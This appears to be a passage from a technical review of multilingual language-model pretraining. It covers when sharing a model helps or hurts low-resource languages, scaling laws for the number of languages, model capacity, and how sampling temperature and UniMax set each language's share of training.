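| 100M tokens | Loss | Loss |
| 1B tokens | Loss, like removing 88% of the text | Loss, like removing 63% of the text |

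The change from gain to loss comes between 1 and 10 million tokens in the smaller models, and between 10 and 100 million in the largest. Each corpus size is ten times the one before, so the results don't show exactly where the change occurs within these ranges. The number of training passes over the corpus also falls as the corpus grows, but this can't explain the change in the smaller models, because the corpora of 1 million and 10 million tokens both had 20 passes.

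The percentages measure text, so they make the losses in performance look larger than they are. The invented curve above flattens as the corpus grows, so a model can lose the equivalent of most of a large corpus and still keep most of its performance. A model that loses the equivalent of 63% of a billion tokens performs like one trained on 370 million. On the curve, that loss lowers the score by 0.28, while a 33% gain at 1 million tokens raises it by 0.17.

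Chang and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to limited capacity, because larger models lost less and gained more, but their biggest model is tiny by current standards. Longpre and colleagues, whose equation covers models of different sizes, found only a mild penalty for adding languages, and it shrank as models grew.

The experiment measures only text prediction, and Chang and colleagues warn that the results may differ for tasks such as reasoning or translation. Binyamin and Sulem (2026) provide some evidence on tasks at a similar scale in French and English. In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, they trained monolingual models on 2.5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and bilingual models on 1.25 million tokens in each language. Because the bilingual models had only half as much French, any gain in French would have to come from the English.

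French did gain in question answering. Binyamin and Sulem trained RoBERTa, a common masked language model, from scratch on this text, and shared training raised its scores on three French question sets from 13.7 to 30.5, from 32.4 to 40.9 and from 65.1 to 69.7. The English scores fell by between 1 and 4 points. The French questions are machine translations of English ones, which may have favoured a model also trained on English. The gain also depended on the kind of text. When RoBERTa and a more compact model, BabyBERTa, were trained on speech addressed to children, five of their six French question-answering scores fell slightly.

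Binyamin and Sulem emphasise a larger gain in textual entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. BabyBERTa's accuracy in French rose from 37.9% to 61.7% when it also trained on English Wikipedia. But guessing would score about 33%, so the monolingual model had barely learned the task. RoBERTa reached 65.5% with French text alone and 66.1% with English added. Most of BabyBERTa's 24-point gain therefore reflects the unusually poor score of its monolingual version. Overall, these results are consistent with a modest benefit from shared pretraining at a few million tokens, though the effect differed between French and English with equal amounts of text.

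### Sharing compared with collecting more text

For a corpus of 1 million tokens, a 33% gain is equivalent to adding about 330,000 tokens of text. That is perhaps 250,000 words, or the length of three novels.

For a language with an active web presence, 250,000 words isn't much text. *Corpus Information for Swahili*, from the Leipzig Corpora Collection, lists a 2022 corpus of 1.04 million words from 2,756 web pages and a 2017 corpus of 6.3 million words from 29,328 pages. At those page lengths, 250,000 words would take roughly 700 to 1,200 pages. One modest crawl of Swahili web pages could collect several times the text needed to match the benefit of sharing.

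Many languages have far less text to crawl than Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers. In *Goldfish*, Chang and colleagues note that many of the world's languages lack even 5 megabytes of publicly available text, roughly 1 million tokens. Most of the 1,572 languages in the earlier collection have at least 100,000 tokens, but largely because of Bible translations. New text in such a language may have to come from scanned books or transcribed speech. At 150 words a minute, 250,000 words is about 28 hours of recordings, and a fluent speaker would need far longer to transcribe them.

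Sharing requires few resources by comparison. Adding 100 million partner tokens to a corpus of 1 million makes training six times longer, but the models are small. The study's roughly 10,000 models took about 17,700 hours on a single graphics card, or under two hours each on average. Chang and colleagues consider multilingual training potentially worthwhile for a language whose speakers are few or hard to reach. They suggest that collecting more text in the language itself, say 50% more, may be more practical where a team can do so.

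A team could also both collect more text and share pretraining with other languages, but the benefits don't simply add up, because sharing helps less as a language's corpus grows and eventually stops helping. If the corpus grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens, sharing with 1 billion tokens from partner languages would help less in the biggest models and do harm in the smaller ones.

New text may also help more or less than the calculation suggests. Chang and colleagues fitted their curves to random samples of one collection and tested the models on text from the same collection. If a language's existing million tokens are mostly scripture, 330,000 tokens of news or conversation would teach a model words and constructions absent from the scripture. A related partner language might supply some of the grammar, but not much of that vocabulary.

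For a language with 1 million tokens of text, a third more text or a successful shared model would improve the output only slightly. Chang and colleagues show how English models trained on different amounts of text complete the words "Goldfish are". With 5 megabytes, or roughly 1 million tokens, the model falls into a loop. With 10 megabytes, it produces "Goldfish are a great way to the best way". A grammatical sentence appears only at 100 megabytes, or roughly 20 million tokens. This is a single prompt in one language, but it suggests that a gain equivalent to a third of a million tokens would make little difference to what users see.

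### Do the results agree with the 2020 study?

Wang and colleagues counted their corpora in sentences, so comparing the studies requires converting sentences to words. AI4Bharat's *IndicNLP Corpora*, a collection of text in Indian languages, averages about 19 words per sentence in Hindi and 13 in Telugu. The 2017 Swahili corpus averages about 22. At those rates, the Wikipedia corpora contained roughly 9.5 million words in Hindi, 3.8 million in Telugu and 4.3 million in Swahili.

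The table below assumes 20 words per sentence for the other languages and between 1.3 and 2 tokens per word for all languages. The English corpus would then have between 1 and 2 billion tokens, close to the largest amount of partner text that Chang and colleagues added. The third column shows what to expect based on their largest models.

| Target corpus in the 2020 study | Estimated tokens | Expected effect of sharing | Effect found |
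|---|---|---|---|
| French and Russian, cut down | 3–4M | Small gain | Gain |
| Telugu | 5–8M | Small gain or little change | Large loss |
| Swahili | 6–9M | Small gain or little change | Small gain |
| Hindi | 12–19M | Little change or a loss | Small loss |
| Arabic | 230–350M | Loss | Loss |
| French and Russian, in full | 340–650M | Loss | Loss |

Seven of the eight corpora fit the expected pattern, and Telugu is the exception. Hindi is the least informative match, because its corpus falls in the range where the effect changes direction. After the conversion, Telugu and Swahili have about the same amount of text, yet their results were very different. Telugu has 50% more sentences than Swahili, but they are shorter, and the published counts are rounded, so either corpus could be the larger.

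The size of the models doesn't explain Telugu's loss either. Wang and colleagues' 2020 models have about 40 million parameters in total, close to the 45.8 million in the later study's largest multilingual models. But most of the later models' parameters are in their two vocabularies. Judging by the published dimensions, their layers hold about 13 million parameters, compared with about 25 million in the layers of the 2020 models. If too little capacity in the layers causes interference, Telugu should have had less interference in the 2020 experiment.

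Other differences between the studies make their results hard to compare. Wang and colleagues trained masked models, which predict a missing word from the words on both sides. A model that uses only the preceding words may respond differently to partner text. Wang and colleagues also used one shared vocabulary for each pair of languages. Swahili can reuse some of English's vocabulary pieces because both languages use the Latin alphabet, but Telugu has its own script. The later study kept each target language's tokenizer fixed, which ruled out any harm from sharing a vocabulary. The shared vocabulary probably wasn't the main cause of Telugu's loss, but it could explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

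The metrics also differ, because the 2020 scores measure task performance after fine-tuning. This probably matters less for Telugu, because Wang and colleagues also tracked how well the models predicted held-out text in Telugu and Swahili. In both languages, the monolingual model was ahead early in training. The bilingual model later overtook it in Swahili, where the monolingual model had begun to overfit, but Wang and colleagues report no such reversal in Telugu. The task scores and text-prediction results therefore agree.

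The largest difference may be how often the training data was repeated. Chang and colleagues stopped at 20 passes over the small corpora because further training often made their models worse. Each of Wang and colleagues' models processed 256 million sequences. If every sequence held a single sentence, the monolingual Swahili model made about 1,300 passes over its corpus and the Telugu model about 850. Masked models tolerate repetition better because the hidden words change from one pass to the next, but so many passes could still have weakened the monolingual baselines and made sharing look better than it was. That might account for some of the gain in Swahili and in the shortened French and Russian corpora. It makes Telugu's loss harder to explain, because the Telugu baseline also repeated its corpus many times and still did better than the shared model.

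Chang and colleagues included Telugu at both 1 million and 10 million tokens, but they report average gains, and Telugu could be a language that loses despite the average. Its loss in 2020 could also have come from the shared vocabulary, or from too small a share of the bilingual training. Retraining the Telugu and English pair with a fixed Telugu tokenizer and the same number of passes over the Telugu text in both models would separate these explanations.

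## Model size and competition for capacity

Chang and colleagues attribute interference mainly to limited capacity, as Conneau, Arivazhagan and their colleagues did earlier. If they are right, interference should shrink as models grow, and low-resource languages should not lose from sharing a large enough model. Experiments with larger models mostly support this, but the best-known formula for the effect fits poorly for languages with very little text.

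### Why a small model makes languages compete

A model has a fixed number of parameters to store spellings, word endings, grammar and facts, and training lowers its average loss over all the text in the mixture. While it has spare capacity, the model can learn a Hindi verb ending without getting worse at Czech. Once the capacity runs out, improving one prediction makes another worse, and training favors whatever lowers the average loss most. If Hindi supplies 1% of the text, it counts for only 1% of that average, so patterns found only in Hindi are among the first the model loses.

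A small corpus contains fewer patterns to learn, so a monolingual model trained on it usually has spare capacity. Partner text can add useful patterns that the small corpus lacks. The capacity explanation therefore predicts that a low-resource language will gain in a large model but may lose in a small model with a lot of partner text.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023) measured each language pair's "effective number of parameters", the size of a separate model that would translate the pair equally well. This number was larger for translation into English than out of it. Changing a pair's share of training moved its loss up or down, but didn't change the rate at which the loss fell as the model grew. A larger model should therefore help a pair with a small share about as much, in proportion, as one with a large share. However,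 the study covered only a few pairs, with hundreds of millions of examples each.

### Translation models of four sizes

Shaham and colleagues tested the capacity explanation by training translation models with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary. Their data paired English with 15 languages, from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on 15.2 million English–Spanish pairs and added between 1.9 and 122 million pairs in French, Czech, Russian and Chinese. When Spanish made up a fifth of the data, it suffered severe interference in the two smallest models, but it suffered none in the 176-million-parameter model and gained in the largest. Adding more data in the other languages made interference worse in the small models but often helped in the large ones.

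They then repeated the experiment with a quarter of the Spanish data, 3.8 million pairs. With 32 times as much partner data as Spanish data, Spanish supplied only about 3% of the training examples, but the largest model's loss on Spanish was still over 10% lower than that of a model of the same size trained on Spanish alone.

The 176-million-parameter model trained on all the Spanish data and the 44-million-parameter model trained on a quarter of it switched from gain to loss at the same proportion of partner data. Both have about 12 parameters per Spanish pair. This suggests that the switching point depends on model size relative to the amount of target-language data, not on model size alone.

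Shaham and colleagues also cut Spanish to 118,000 pairs, which they compare to translating 30 novels. With so little Spanish, the choice of partner language mattered somewhat. French helped more than the other languages when the model was big enough, and Chinese helped less. These differences shrank at every model size with the full Spanish data.

The effect of model size is clearer for the languages that actually have little data in this collection. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English. In each cell, the first score is from a model trained on that language pair alone, and the second is from a model trained on all 15 pairs in their natural proportions.

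| Language | Sentence pairs | 11M parameters | 44M | 176M | 704M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 51.8M | 19.6 → 16.7 | 22.1 → 20.3 | 23.1 → 22.4 | 22.9 → 23.4 |
| Spanish | 15.2M | 31.7 → 27.4 | 33.8 → 31.0 | 34.2 → 33.6 | 34.4 → 34.8 |
| Estonian | 2.2M | 17.5 → 10.4 | 17.4 → 14.5 | 17.1 → 18.0 | 16.9 → 19.2 |
| Latvian | 0.64M | 12.1 → 8.0 | 12.0 → 12.1 | 11.5 → 14.6 | 10.8 → 16.3 |
| Romanian | 0.61M | 22.4 → 15.6 | 22.1 → 21.0 | 21.6 → 23.9 | 21.4 → 26.1 |
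| Hindi | 0.31M | 6.5 → 4.8 | 4.8 → 7.9 | 4.0 → 12.4 | 3.8 → 14.4 |

Sharing hurt 13 of the 15 languages in the smallest model, nine in the next, seven in the third and none in the largest. The seven it hurt in the third model, which had 176 million parameters, were those with the most data. Low-resource languages therefore also lost when the model was very small, but they began to benefit from sharing at a smaller model size than high-resource languages did.

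Part of the gain for small languages comes from a decline in the separate models used as the baseline. Hindi's separate model fell from 6.5 to 3.8 as it grew, probably because a large model overfits 306,000 sentence pairs. But the largest shared model scored 14.4 in Hindi, more than twice the score of the best separate model of any size. It also beat the best separate models in Latvian and Romanian by about 4 points each.

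Interference was much rarer in translation into English. In the Spanish experiments, it appeared only in the 11-million-parameter model, and only with a lot of data. This is consistent with Fernandes and colleagues' finding that the effective number of parameters is larger in that direction.

These are translation models, which learn from pairs of translated sentences, so the sizes at which sharing starts to help may not apply to models that learn from plain text. Shaham and colleagues also note that their collection has only 15 languages and about 200 million examples, and that the high-resource data may be cleaner. They do not establish how large a model must be to avoid interference among a hundred or more languages.

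### Sampling temperature in small and large models

A developer who can't afford a larger model can still change how often each language appears in training. The usual way is to set a sampling temperature, T. The probability of drawing an example from a language with D examples is proportional to

D^(1/T)

At T = 1, each language's share of the training examples matches its share of the data. Czech has 169 times as much data as Hindi in this collection, so the model trains on 169 Czech examples for every Hindi one. The ratio falls to 13 at T = 2 and to 2.8 at T = 5.

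Many earlier projects used T = 5, following Arivazhagan and colleagues. Shaham and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5 and found that the best value depends on model size.

| Language and model | Trained alone | Shared, T = 1 | Shared, T = 2 | Shared, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, 11M parameters | 6.5 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| Czech, 11M parameters | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| Hindi, 704M parameters | 3.8 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
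| Czech, 704M parameters | 22.9 | 23.4 | 23.0 | 21.9 |

In the smallest model, raising the temperature turned Hindi's loss into a large gain, while Czech lost another 2 points. This trade-off would be expected if the languages were competing for capacity. In the largest model, a temperature of 5 lowered the scores of both languages. Shaham and colleagues conclude that larger models usually do best at a temperature of 1 or 2, and that some earlier reports of severe interference may have resulted from a poorly chosen temperature.

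Some of the smallest languages are exceptions. Gujarati, with half as much data as Hindi, scored 10.3 in the largest model at T = 1 and 13.0 at T = 5.

The Hindi results also complicate the capacity explanation. The 11-million-parameter model had enough capacity to translate Hindi better than a separate model did when it was trained on enough Hindi. At T = 1, only about one training example in 600 was Hindi, so Hindi's loss came from its small share of training as well as from the model's size.

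### Capacity or too little training?

Many experiments that seem to show a shortage of capacity have more than one possible explanation. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tests models that convert informal spelling into standard spelling. In a model of fixed size, performance peaked at a small number of languages. By 12 languages, it had fallen by about 52% when the total amount of data was capped, and still by about 40% when each new language brought more data. But the paper uses "capacity" to cover three possible causes, and its design can't separate them: fewer parameters per language, less training per language and conflict between languages.

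*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* challenges the idea that languages must run out of room in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words or sentences. It proves that the length of these lists needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The proof gives every concept one set of coordinates that all languages share, then adds a few more to mark the language. Thirty extra coordinates are enough for 7,000 languages, while real models typically use hundreds or thousands in total.

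The proof shows that representing the same meanings in many languages takes little extra capacity. But it assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and it doesn't count the parameters a model needs to learn each language's words and grammar. It therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of capacity in a real model.

The same paper also reports on small models trained on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of settings. Embedding quality clearly declined under four of them. The other four generally kept the amount of text in the tested languages high. Some of the decline that researchers attribute to capacity may therefore come from training on less text in each language.

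Model size still matters when researchers hold that amount fixed, as the larger model's recovery in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* shows. Clear losses also seem less common in larger models. Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse of multilinguality in models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters as the number of languages rose from 25 to 400. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) studies the training that teaches a pretrained model particular tasks. It reports a clear decline from added languages only in its smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and on only one of two tasks.

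### A law for the number of languages

Longpre and colleagues carried out 774 training runs for *ATLAS*. They used models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text from MADLAD-400, a web corpus of more than 400 languages, and measured loss in 48 languages. Most of the runs trained monolingual or bilingual models, or continued the training of a multilingual one. To find out how much larger a model must be for each added language, they trained 120 models on 12 mixtures, each with equal amounts of text from 4 to 50 languages.

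They summarised the results in a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

Here L is the loss in one target language, K is the number of languages in the mixture, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the target language. The other symbols are constants that Longpre and colleagues estimated from their runs.

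L∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.

The term A·K^φ / N^α is the part of the law that represents competition for capacity. It is the error from having too small a model, and it falls as the model size N grows. The estimated φ is 0.11, so this error rises by about 8% each time the number of languages K doubles.

The term B·K^ψ / D^β is the error that comes from having too little target-language text, and it falls as D grows. The estimated ψ is −0.04, so this error also falls by about 3% each time the number of languages doubles. This is positive transfer, since the partner languages make up for some of the missing text.

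Adding languages therefore raises the capacity error and lowers the data error, and the net effect depends on how large each one is to begin with. Going from 1 language to 50 multiplies the capacity error by 1.54 and the data error by 0.86. The table applies these multipliers to invented starting values, with the amount of target-language text held fixed.

| Case | Capacity error + data error, alone | With 49 partner languages | Change in loss |
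|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of text | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 | +0.12 |
| Plenty of text, larger model | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.15 + 0.26 = 0.41 | +0.01 |
| Little text | 0.30 + 1.50 = 1.80 | 0.46 + 1.28 = 1.74 | −0.06 |

With these exponents, a language gains from 49 partners only if its data error is at least 3.7 times its capacity error. This is most likely when the language has little text and the model is large. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models. Under the law, a low-resource language can also lose if the model is small enough for the capacity error to dominate.

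The equation accounts for at least 87% of the variation in loss across the runs. Longpre and colleagues also found that enlarging the model offsets the penalty for added languages more effectively than training on more tokens does.

### What it takes to quadruple the number of languages

The law can also show how much a developer must enlarge a model to add languages without making the existing ones worse. The cheapest way is to keep each of the two errors at its old value. If the number of languages grows by a factor of r, this requires:

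- model size × r^(φ/α)
- tokens per language × r^(ψ/β)
- total tokens × r^(1 + ψ/β)

Longpre and colleagues calculate that a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens to cover four times as many languages. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 3.84 (1.4 × 2.74). Each language gets about 32% fewer tokens than before (2.74 / 4 = 0.685). InfoQ (2026) gives factors of 1.18 for parameters and 1.66 for tokens for doubling the number of languages.

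Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 10 languages with 10 billion tokens each. According to the law, expanding it to 40 languages while maintaining performance on the original 10 would take 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens in total, or 6.85 billion per language. Each original language would need about a third less text because transfer from the new languages would compensate.

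Training four separate 10-language models would take 4 times the original compute, so the shared model saves only about 4%. Its main advantage is that a developer stores and runs one model of 1.4 billion parameters instead of four with 4 billion in total.

The result is quite sensitive to ψ, which is close to zero. If ψ were exactly zero, each language would need as much text as before, and compute would rise by a factor of 5.6 instead of 3.84.

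### Languages without enough text

The law rests on two simplifications that matter a great deal for low-resource languages. It assumes that every language supplies the same number of training tokens, and it counts a repeated token as if it were new. (A separate equation in the same paper does discount repeated text.)

In the 40-language example, each language needs 6.85 billion tokens. Hindi has 7.9 billion in MADLAD-400, which is just enough. Swahili has 770 million, so training would take about nine passes over the Swahili corpus. A language with 10 million tokens would need 685 passes, and the law would predict the same benefit from them as from 6.85 billion tokens of fresh text. That isn't realistic, since Chang and colleagues limited their small corpora to 20 passes.

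The mixtures with up to 32 languages contain almost only widely written languages, such as German, Japanese and Turkish. Languages such as Bambara, Ewe, Guarani, Oromo and Samoan appear only in the mixture of 50, so the experiment can't show how their loss changes as a mixture grows from 4 languages to 32. The law is best read as describing languages that have enough text to fill an equal share of training.

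### Models with up to 200 languages

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) went further in both respects. They trained models on 1, 12, 50 and 200 languages, sampled the languages unevenly, and fitted a law that discounts repeated text.

A mixture-of-experts model increases capacity with little change in the computing needed for each token. Some of its layers exist in several versions, called experts, and each token passes through only one expert in each of these layers. With 32 experts, a model that uses 190 million parameters per token stores 2.2 billion in total. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token.

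The main comparison covers the same 12 languages in mixtures of 12 and 200 languages, with the number of training tokens in each of the 12 held equal. In dense models, the larger mixture raised the average loss by 0.080. With 32 experts, it raised the loss by 0.014, which is 83% less. When the comparison was repeated at one model size with three random seeds, the increase was 84%, 83% and 66% smaller with experts. Because the 12 languages had equal training in both mixtures, these results are good evidence that a shortage of capacity causes much of the increase in loss.

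A second comparison, between 50 and 200 languages, includes low-resource ones. A positive number means that the larger mixture did harm.

| Languages | Number | Change in loss, dense model | Change in loss, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 20 | +0.046 | +0.006 |
| Medium-resource | 6 | +0.023 | −0.015 |
| Low-resource | 16 | +0.022 | −0.018 |

Adding 150 languages to dense models hurt low-resource languages, though only about half as much as high-resource ones. With more capacity, low-resource languages gained from the addition. Even languages with little text can therefore do worse when more languages are added to a model with limited capacity. The comparison has no monolingual baseline, so it doesn't show whether low-resource languages would have done better alone.

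The effect also reversed during training. In the largest of these models, the 12 languages at first did better in the mixture of 200 than in the mixture of 12, but later did worse. With 32 experts, the reversal came after about 2.7 times as much compute. This fits the division into two errors. Early on, a model has read little text in each language and benefits from the partner languages. Later, capacity becomes the main constraint.

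Dag and colleagues also tested the language-count law from *ATLAS* by fitting it to their own models with up to 50 languages and using it to predict the loss with 200. The typical error was 0.63, about eight times the penalty they were trying to predict, compared with 0.04 for their own law. The test may be somewhat unfair, because they fitted the *ATLAS* law separately for each language, and 38 of the 50 languages appeared in only one of the smaller mixtures. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the fourfold calculation to go from 50 languages to 200.

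Average performance can also recover while some languages remain worse off. Dag and colleagues started with a 50-language model with 32 experts, then expanded the language mixture to 200 without changing the model's size. With 1.92 times the original compute, the average loss over the first 50 languages returned to its old level, but 32 of them were still worse off, including some low-resource ones. Returning all 50 to their original levels took 2.32 times the original compute.

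## How a language's share of training is set

The size of a language's corpus and its share of training are different things. Corpus size is the amount of unique data, or distinct text, and a developer can increase it only by collecting more. The share is the fraction of all training tokens that comes from the language, and the developer chooses it. Together they determine how many passes the model makes over the corpus:

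passes = share × training budget / corpus size

The training budget is the total number of tokens the model is trained on, counting repeats. If a low-resource language's share of that budget is too small, the model gets little training in it, and if the share is too large, the model trains on the same few texts hundreds of times. Either mistake can make a shared model worse than a monolingual baseline, even if the languages don't conflict.

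### Temperature sampling

Most developers set the shares with a sampling temperature, T, which makes each language's share proportional to D^(1/T), where D is the size of the language's corpus. Some papers report the exponent 1/T instead of T. An exponent of 0.3 means a temperature of about 3.3.

Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens drawn from two languages, one with a corpus of 1 million tokens and the other with 1 billion. At T = 3.3, the thousandfold difference in corpus size becomes a 1,000^(1/3.3), or about 8.1-fold, difference in training share. The smaller language therefore gets about 11% of the training budget, or 1.1 billion tokens.

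| Temperature | Small language's share | Passes over the small corpus | Passes over the large corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3% | about 310 | 9.7 |
| 3.3 | 11% | about 1,100 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 20% | about 2,000 | 8.0 |

Raising T from 1 to 3.3 cuts the large language's training by only about a ninth, but it raises the small language's passes over its corpus from 10 to 1,100. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found that a scarce corpus mixed with plentiful other text did best with at most 15 to 20 passes, though the smallest language corpus it tested had 50 million tokens. In this section's example, the small language would reach 20 passes at a temperature of only about 1.1.

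The temperatures in use are higher than that. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, list 1.43 for multilingual BERT, 2 for XLM, and 3.33 for both XLM-R and mT5, Google's model for 101 languages. They point out that a single temperature controls both the balance between large languages and how often the text of small ones is repeated. mT5's web corpus, mC4, has 70 times as much English as Chinese, and a temperature of 3.33 reduces that to 3.4 times as much in training. With a budget of a trillion tokens, the same temperature repeats the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. Treating English and Chinese equally would require a still higher temperature, which would repeat the smallest languages even more.

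### Capping the number of passes

UniMax (Chung et al.) gives every language an equal share of the training budget unless that would take more than a chosen number of passes over the language's corpus. It goes through the languages from the smallest corpus to the largest, dividing the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages at each step. If a language's share exceeds the cap, the language gets only the capped amount, and the rest goes to the languages still to come.

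The table compares the methods for three corpora and a budget of 10 billion tokens, with the UniMax cap at 10 passes.

| Corpus | Natural proportions | T = 3.3 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M tokens | 0.001% (0.1 passes) | 2.4% (239 passes) | 0.1% (10 passes) |
| 1B tokens | 1% (0.1 passes) | 19% (1.9 passes) | 50% (5 passes) |
| 100B tokens | 99% (0.1 passes) | 78% (0.08 passes) | 50% (0.05 passes) |

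Chung and colleagues tested UniMax in models with 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters, with a cap of one pass. They fine-tuned the models on TyDi QA, a question-answering benchmark with questions written by native speakers. UniMax had the best average score at every size. The scores below are for the largest model, and the languages are ranked by amount of text.

| Language | T = 1 | T = 3.33 | UniMax |
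|---|---|---|---|
| English (1st) | 79.1 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Bengali (37th) | 83.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Telugu (59th) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| Swahili (62nd) | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| Average of nine languages | 82.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

English made up 47.7% of training at T = 1 and about 1% under UniMax, yet its score differed by only one point. Reducing the training share of a language with a very large corpus can therefore do little harm to its score.

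The benchmark provides less evidence about small languages. Its smallest language, Swahili, has 4.1 billion characters in the updated version of the corpus, or roughly a billion tokens, and about 45 languages have less. For those, a cap of one pass can mean very little training. In a trillion-token run, Yoruba would get 0.01% of training under UniMax and 0.24% at T = 3.33. Raising the cap lowered the average score slightly, from 82.2 to 81.5 at 5 passes and 81.8 at 10, but that average includes none of these smaller languages, which most need the extra passes.

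Chung and colleagues tracked the loss on Yoruba. At T = 3.33, their largest model overfitted Yoruba, while training with UniMax led to no overfitting and narrowed the gap between Yoruba and English. This is encouraging, though each method used its own vocabulary, so the losses aren't directly comparable between methods.

A developer may also have reason not to favor small languages. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 12-language model whose developers cared most about English and Russian. In their tests, temperature sampling and UniMax both helped the smaller languages but hurt English and Russian, so they kept the natural proportions.

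### A scaling law for choosing shares

A developer who can say how much each language matters can calculate the shares instead of picking a temperature. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained more than 100 models on 23 languages and fitted a law for each of five language families:

L_i = (E_i + A_i / N^α_i + B_i / D^β_i) × p_i^(−γ_i)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the total training budget in tokens, and p_i is the family's share of that budget. The part in brackets is the loss the family would have if it got the whole budget. The last factor raises the loss as the share shrinks, and γ_i determines how fast. The estimated γ is 0.131 for the Indic family, which includes Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, and 0.068 for the Germanic family. Halving a family's share raises its loss by about 9.5% for Indic and 4.8% for Germanic. This increase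 isn't a measure of interference, because the total budget is fixed and halving the share also halves the number of tokens the family is trained on.

Under the law, a family's loss depends only on its own share of training, not on which families make up the rest. To test this assumption, He and colleagues held the Romance languages at 20% or 50% of training and varied the proportions of Germanic and Slavic. The Romance loss barely changed. When they instead split the Indic languages between two groups, each group's loss also depended on the other's share, which suggests that most transfer happens within families.

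The best shares are those at which moving a little training from one family to another no longer lowers the total loss. When γ is small, this gives a simple rule:

p_i is proportional to w_i × L*_i × γ_i

L*_i is the bracketed loss, and w_i is the weight the developer gives the family. He et al. found that γ doesn't change with model size, and the shares they calculated with an 85-million-parameter model also worked well at 1.2 billion parameters.

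The calculated shares depend heavily on the weights. The Indic languages make up 7.9% of the tokens. With equal weights, the rule gives them about 12% of training. If the developer instead measures each family's loss relative to what it would be with the whole budget, the Indic share rises to 30%. The difference arises because Indic text has a low loss per token, which He and colleagues attribute to the tokenizer, so with equal weights, improving it lowers the total only slightly. The choice between 12% and 30% is mostly a judgment about how much Indic speakers matter relative to others, which the equation can't settle. The gain from optimizing is also small. With equal weights, the calculated shares gave a total loss of 10.969, compared with 10.974 when each family got a fifth.

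The law is of limited use for a single low-resource language. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) points out that it can't predict the loss of one language or divide a family's share among its members, so it can't be used to decide how much of the Indic share should go to Nepali. It also has no term for repeated text. Its assumption that families don't affect one another may be too strong. The law would predict the same loss in Chinese whether the other half of the training data was Japanese or Spanish, although Japanese uses many Chinese characters. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a way of setting shares that accounts for interactions between languages.

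Foroutan and colleagues also found transfer across families. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages with either English or Russian as the dominant language. The two helped about equally until the dominant language reached half of the mixture. From 60% upward, when the other languages had little text left, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss.

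### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues also ran the largest test of how sampling changes the effect of adding languages. They compared two ways of adding English and found that English did harm mainly by displacing other text, both in models with 1.1 billion parameters and in models with 3 billion. But the comparison didn't include languages with very little text. Of its 30 languages, Haitian Creole had the least, and it still supplied about 700 million training tokens when the amount of non-English text was fixed.

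The test with more languages used 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40 billion of these. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages with the most text, either in natural proportions or with temperature sampling at a temperature of 3.3. As the number of languages grew, the average loss in the non-English languages stayed about the same under natural proportions but rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling.

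The two methods produce very different mixtures. The next table, calculated from the published totals, shows how each divides the 60 billion non-English tokens among 400 languages.

| Languages, by amount of text | Natural: whole group | Natural: per language | T = 3.3: whole group | T = 3.3: per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–25th | 55.0B | 2.2B | 22.1B | 880M |
| 26th–50th | 4.3B | 170M | 11.0B | 440M |
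| 51st–100th | 0.8B | 15M | 10.4B | 210M |
| 101st–200th | 0.09B | 0.9M | 9.0B | 90M |
| 201st–400th | about 0.01B | about 0.05M | 7.6B | 38M |

Under natural proportions, the last 200 languages together supply about 10 million tokens, or one in every 10,000 that the model reads. A model of 200 languages and a model of 400 therefore train on almost the same text, so a change in the loss would have been surprising. The result shows that a developer can add small languages this way with almost no harm to the larger ones, but the small languages get almost no training, averaging about 50,000 tokens each, which is less than a short novel.

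### Does noisy data explain the rise?

Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise under temperature sampling to data quality. Text in very small languages tends to be noisier, and a higher temperature puts more of it into training. They conclude that developers should focus on collecting and cleaning text in small languages, since the number of languages isn't itself the problem.

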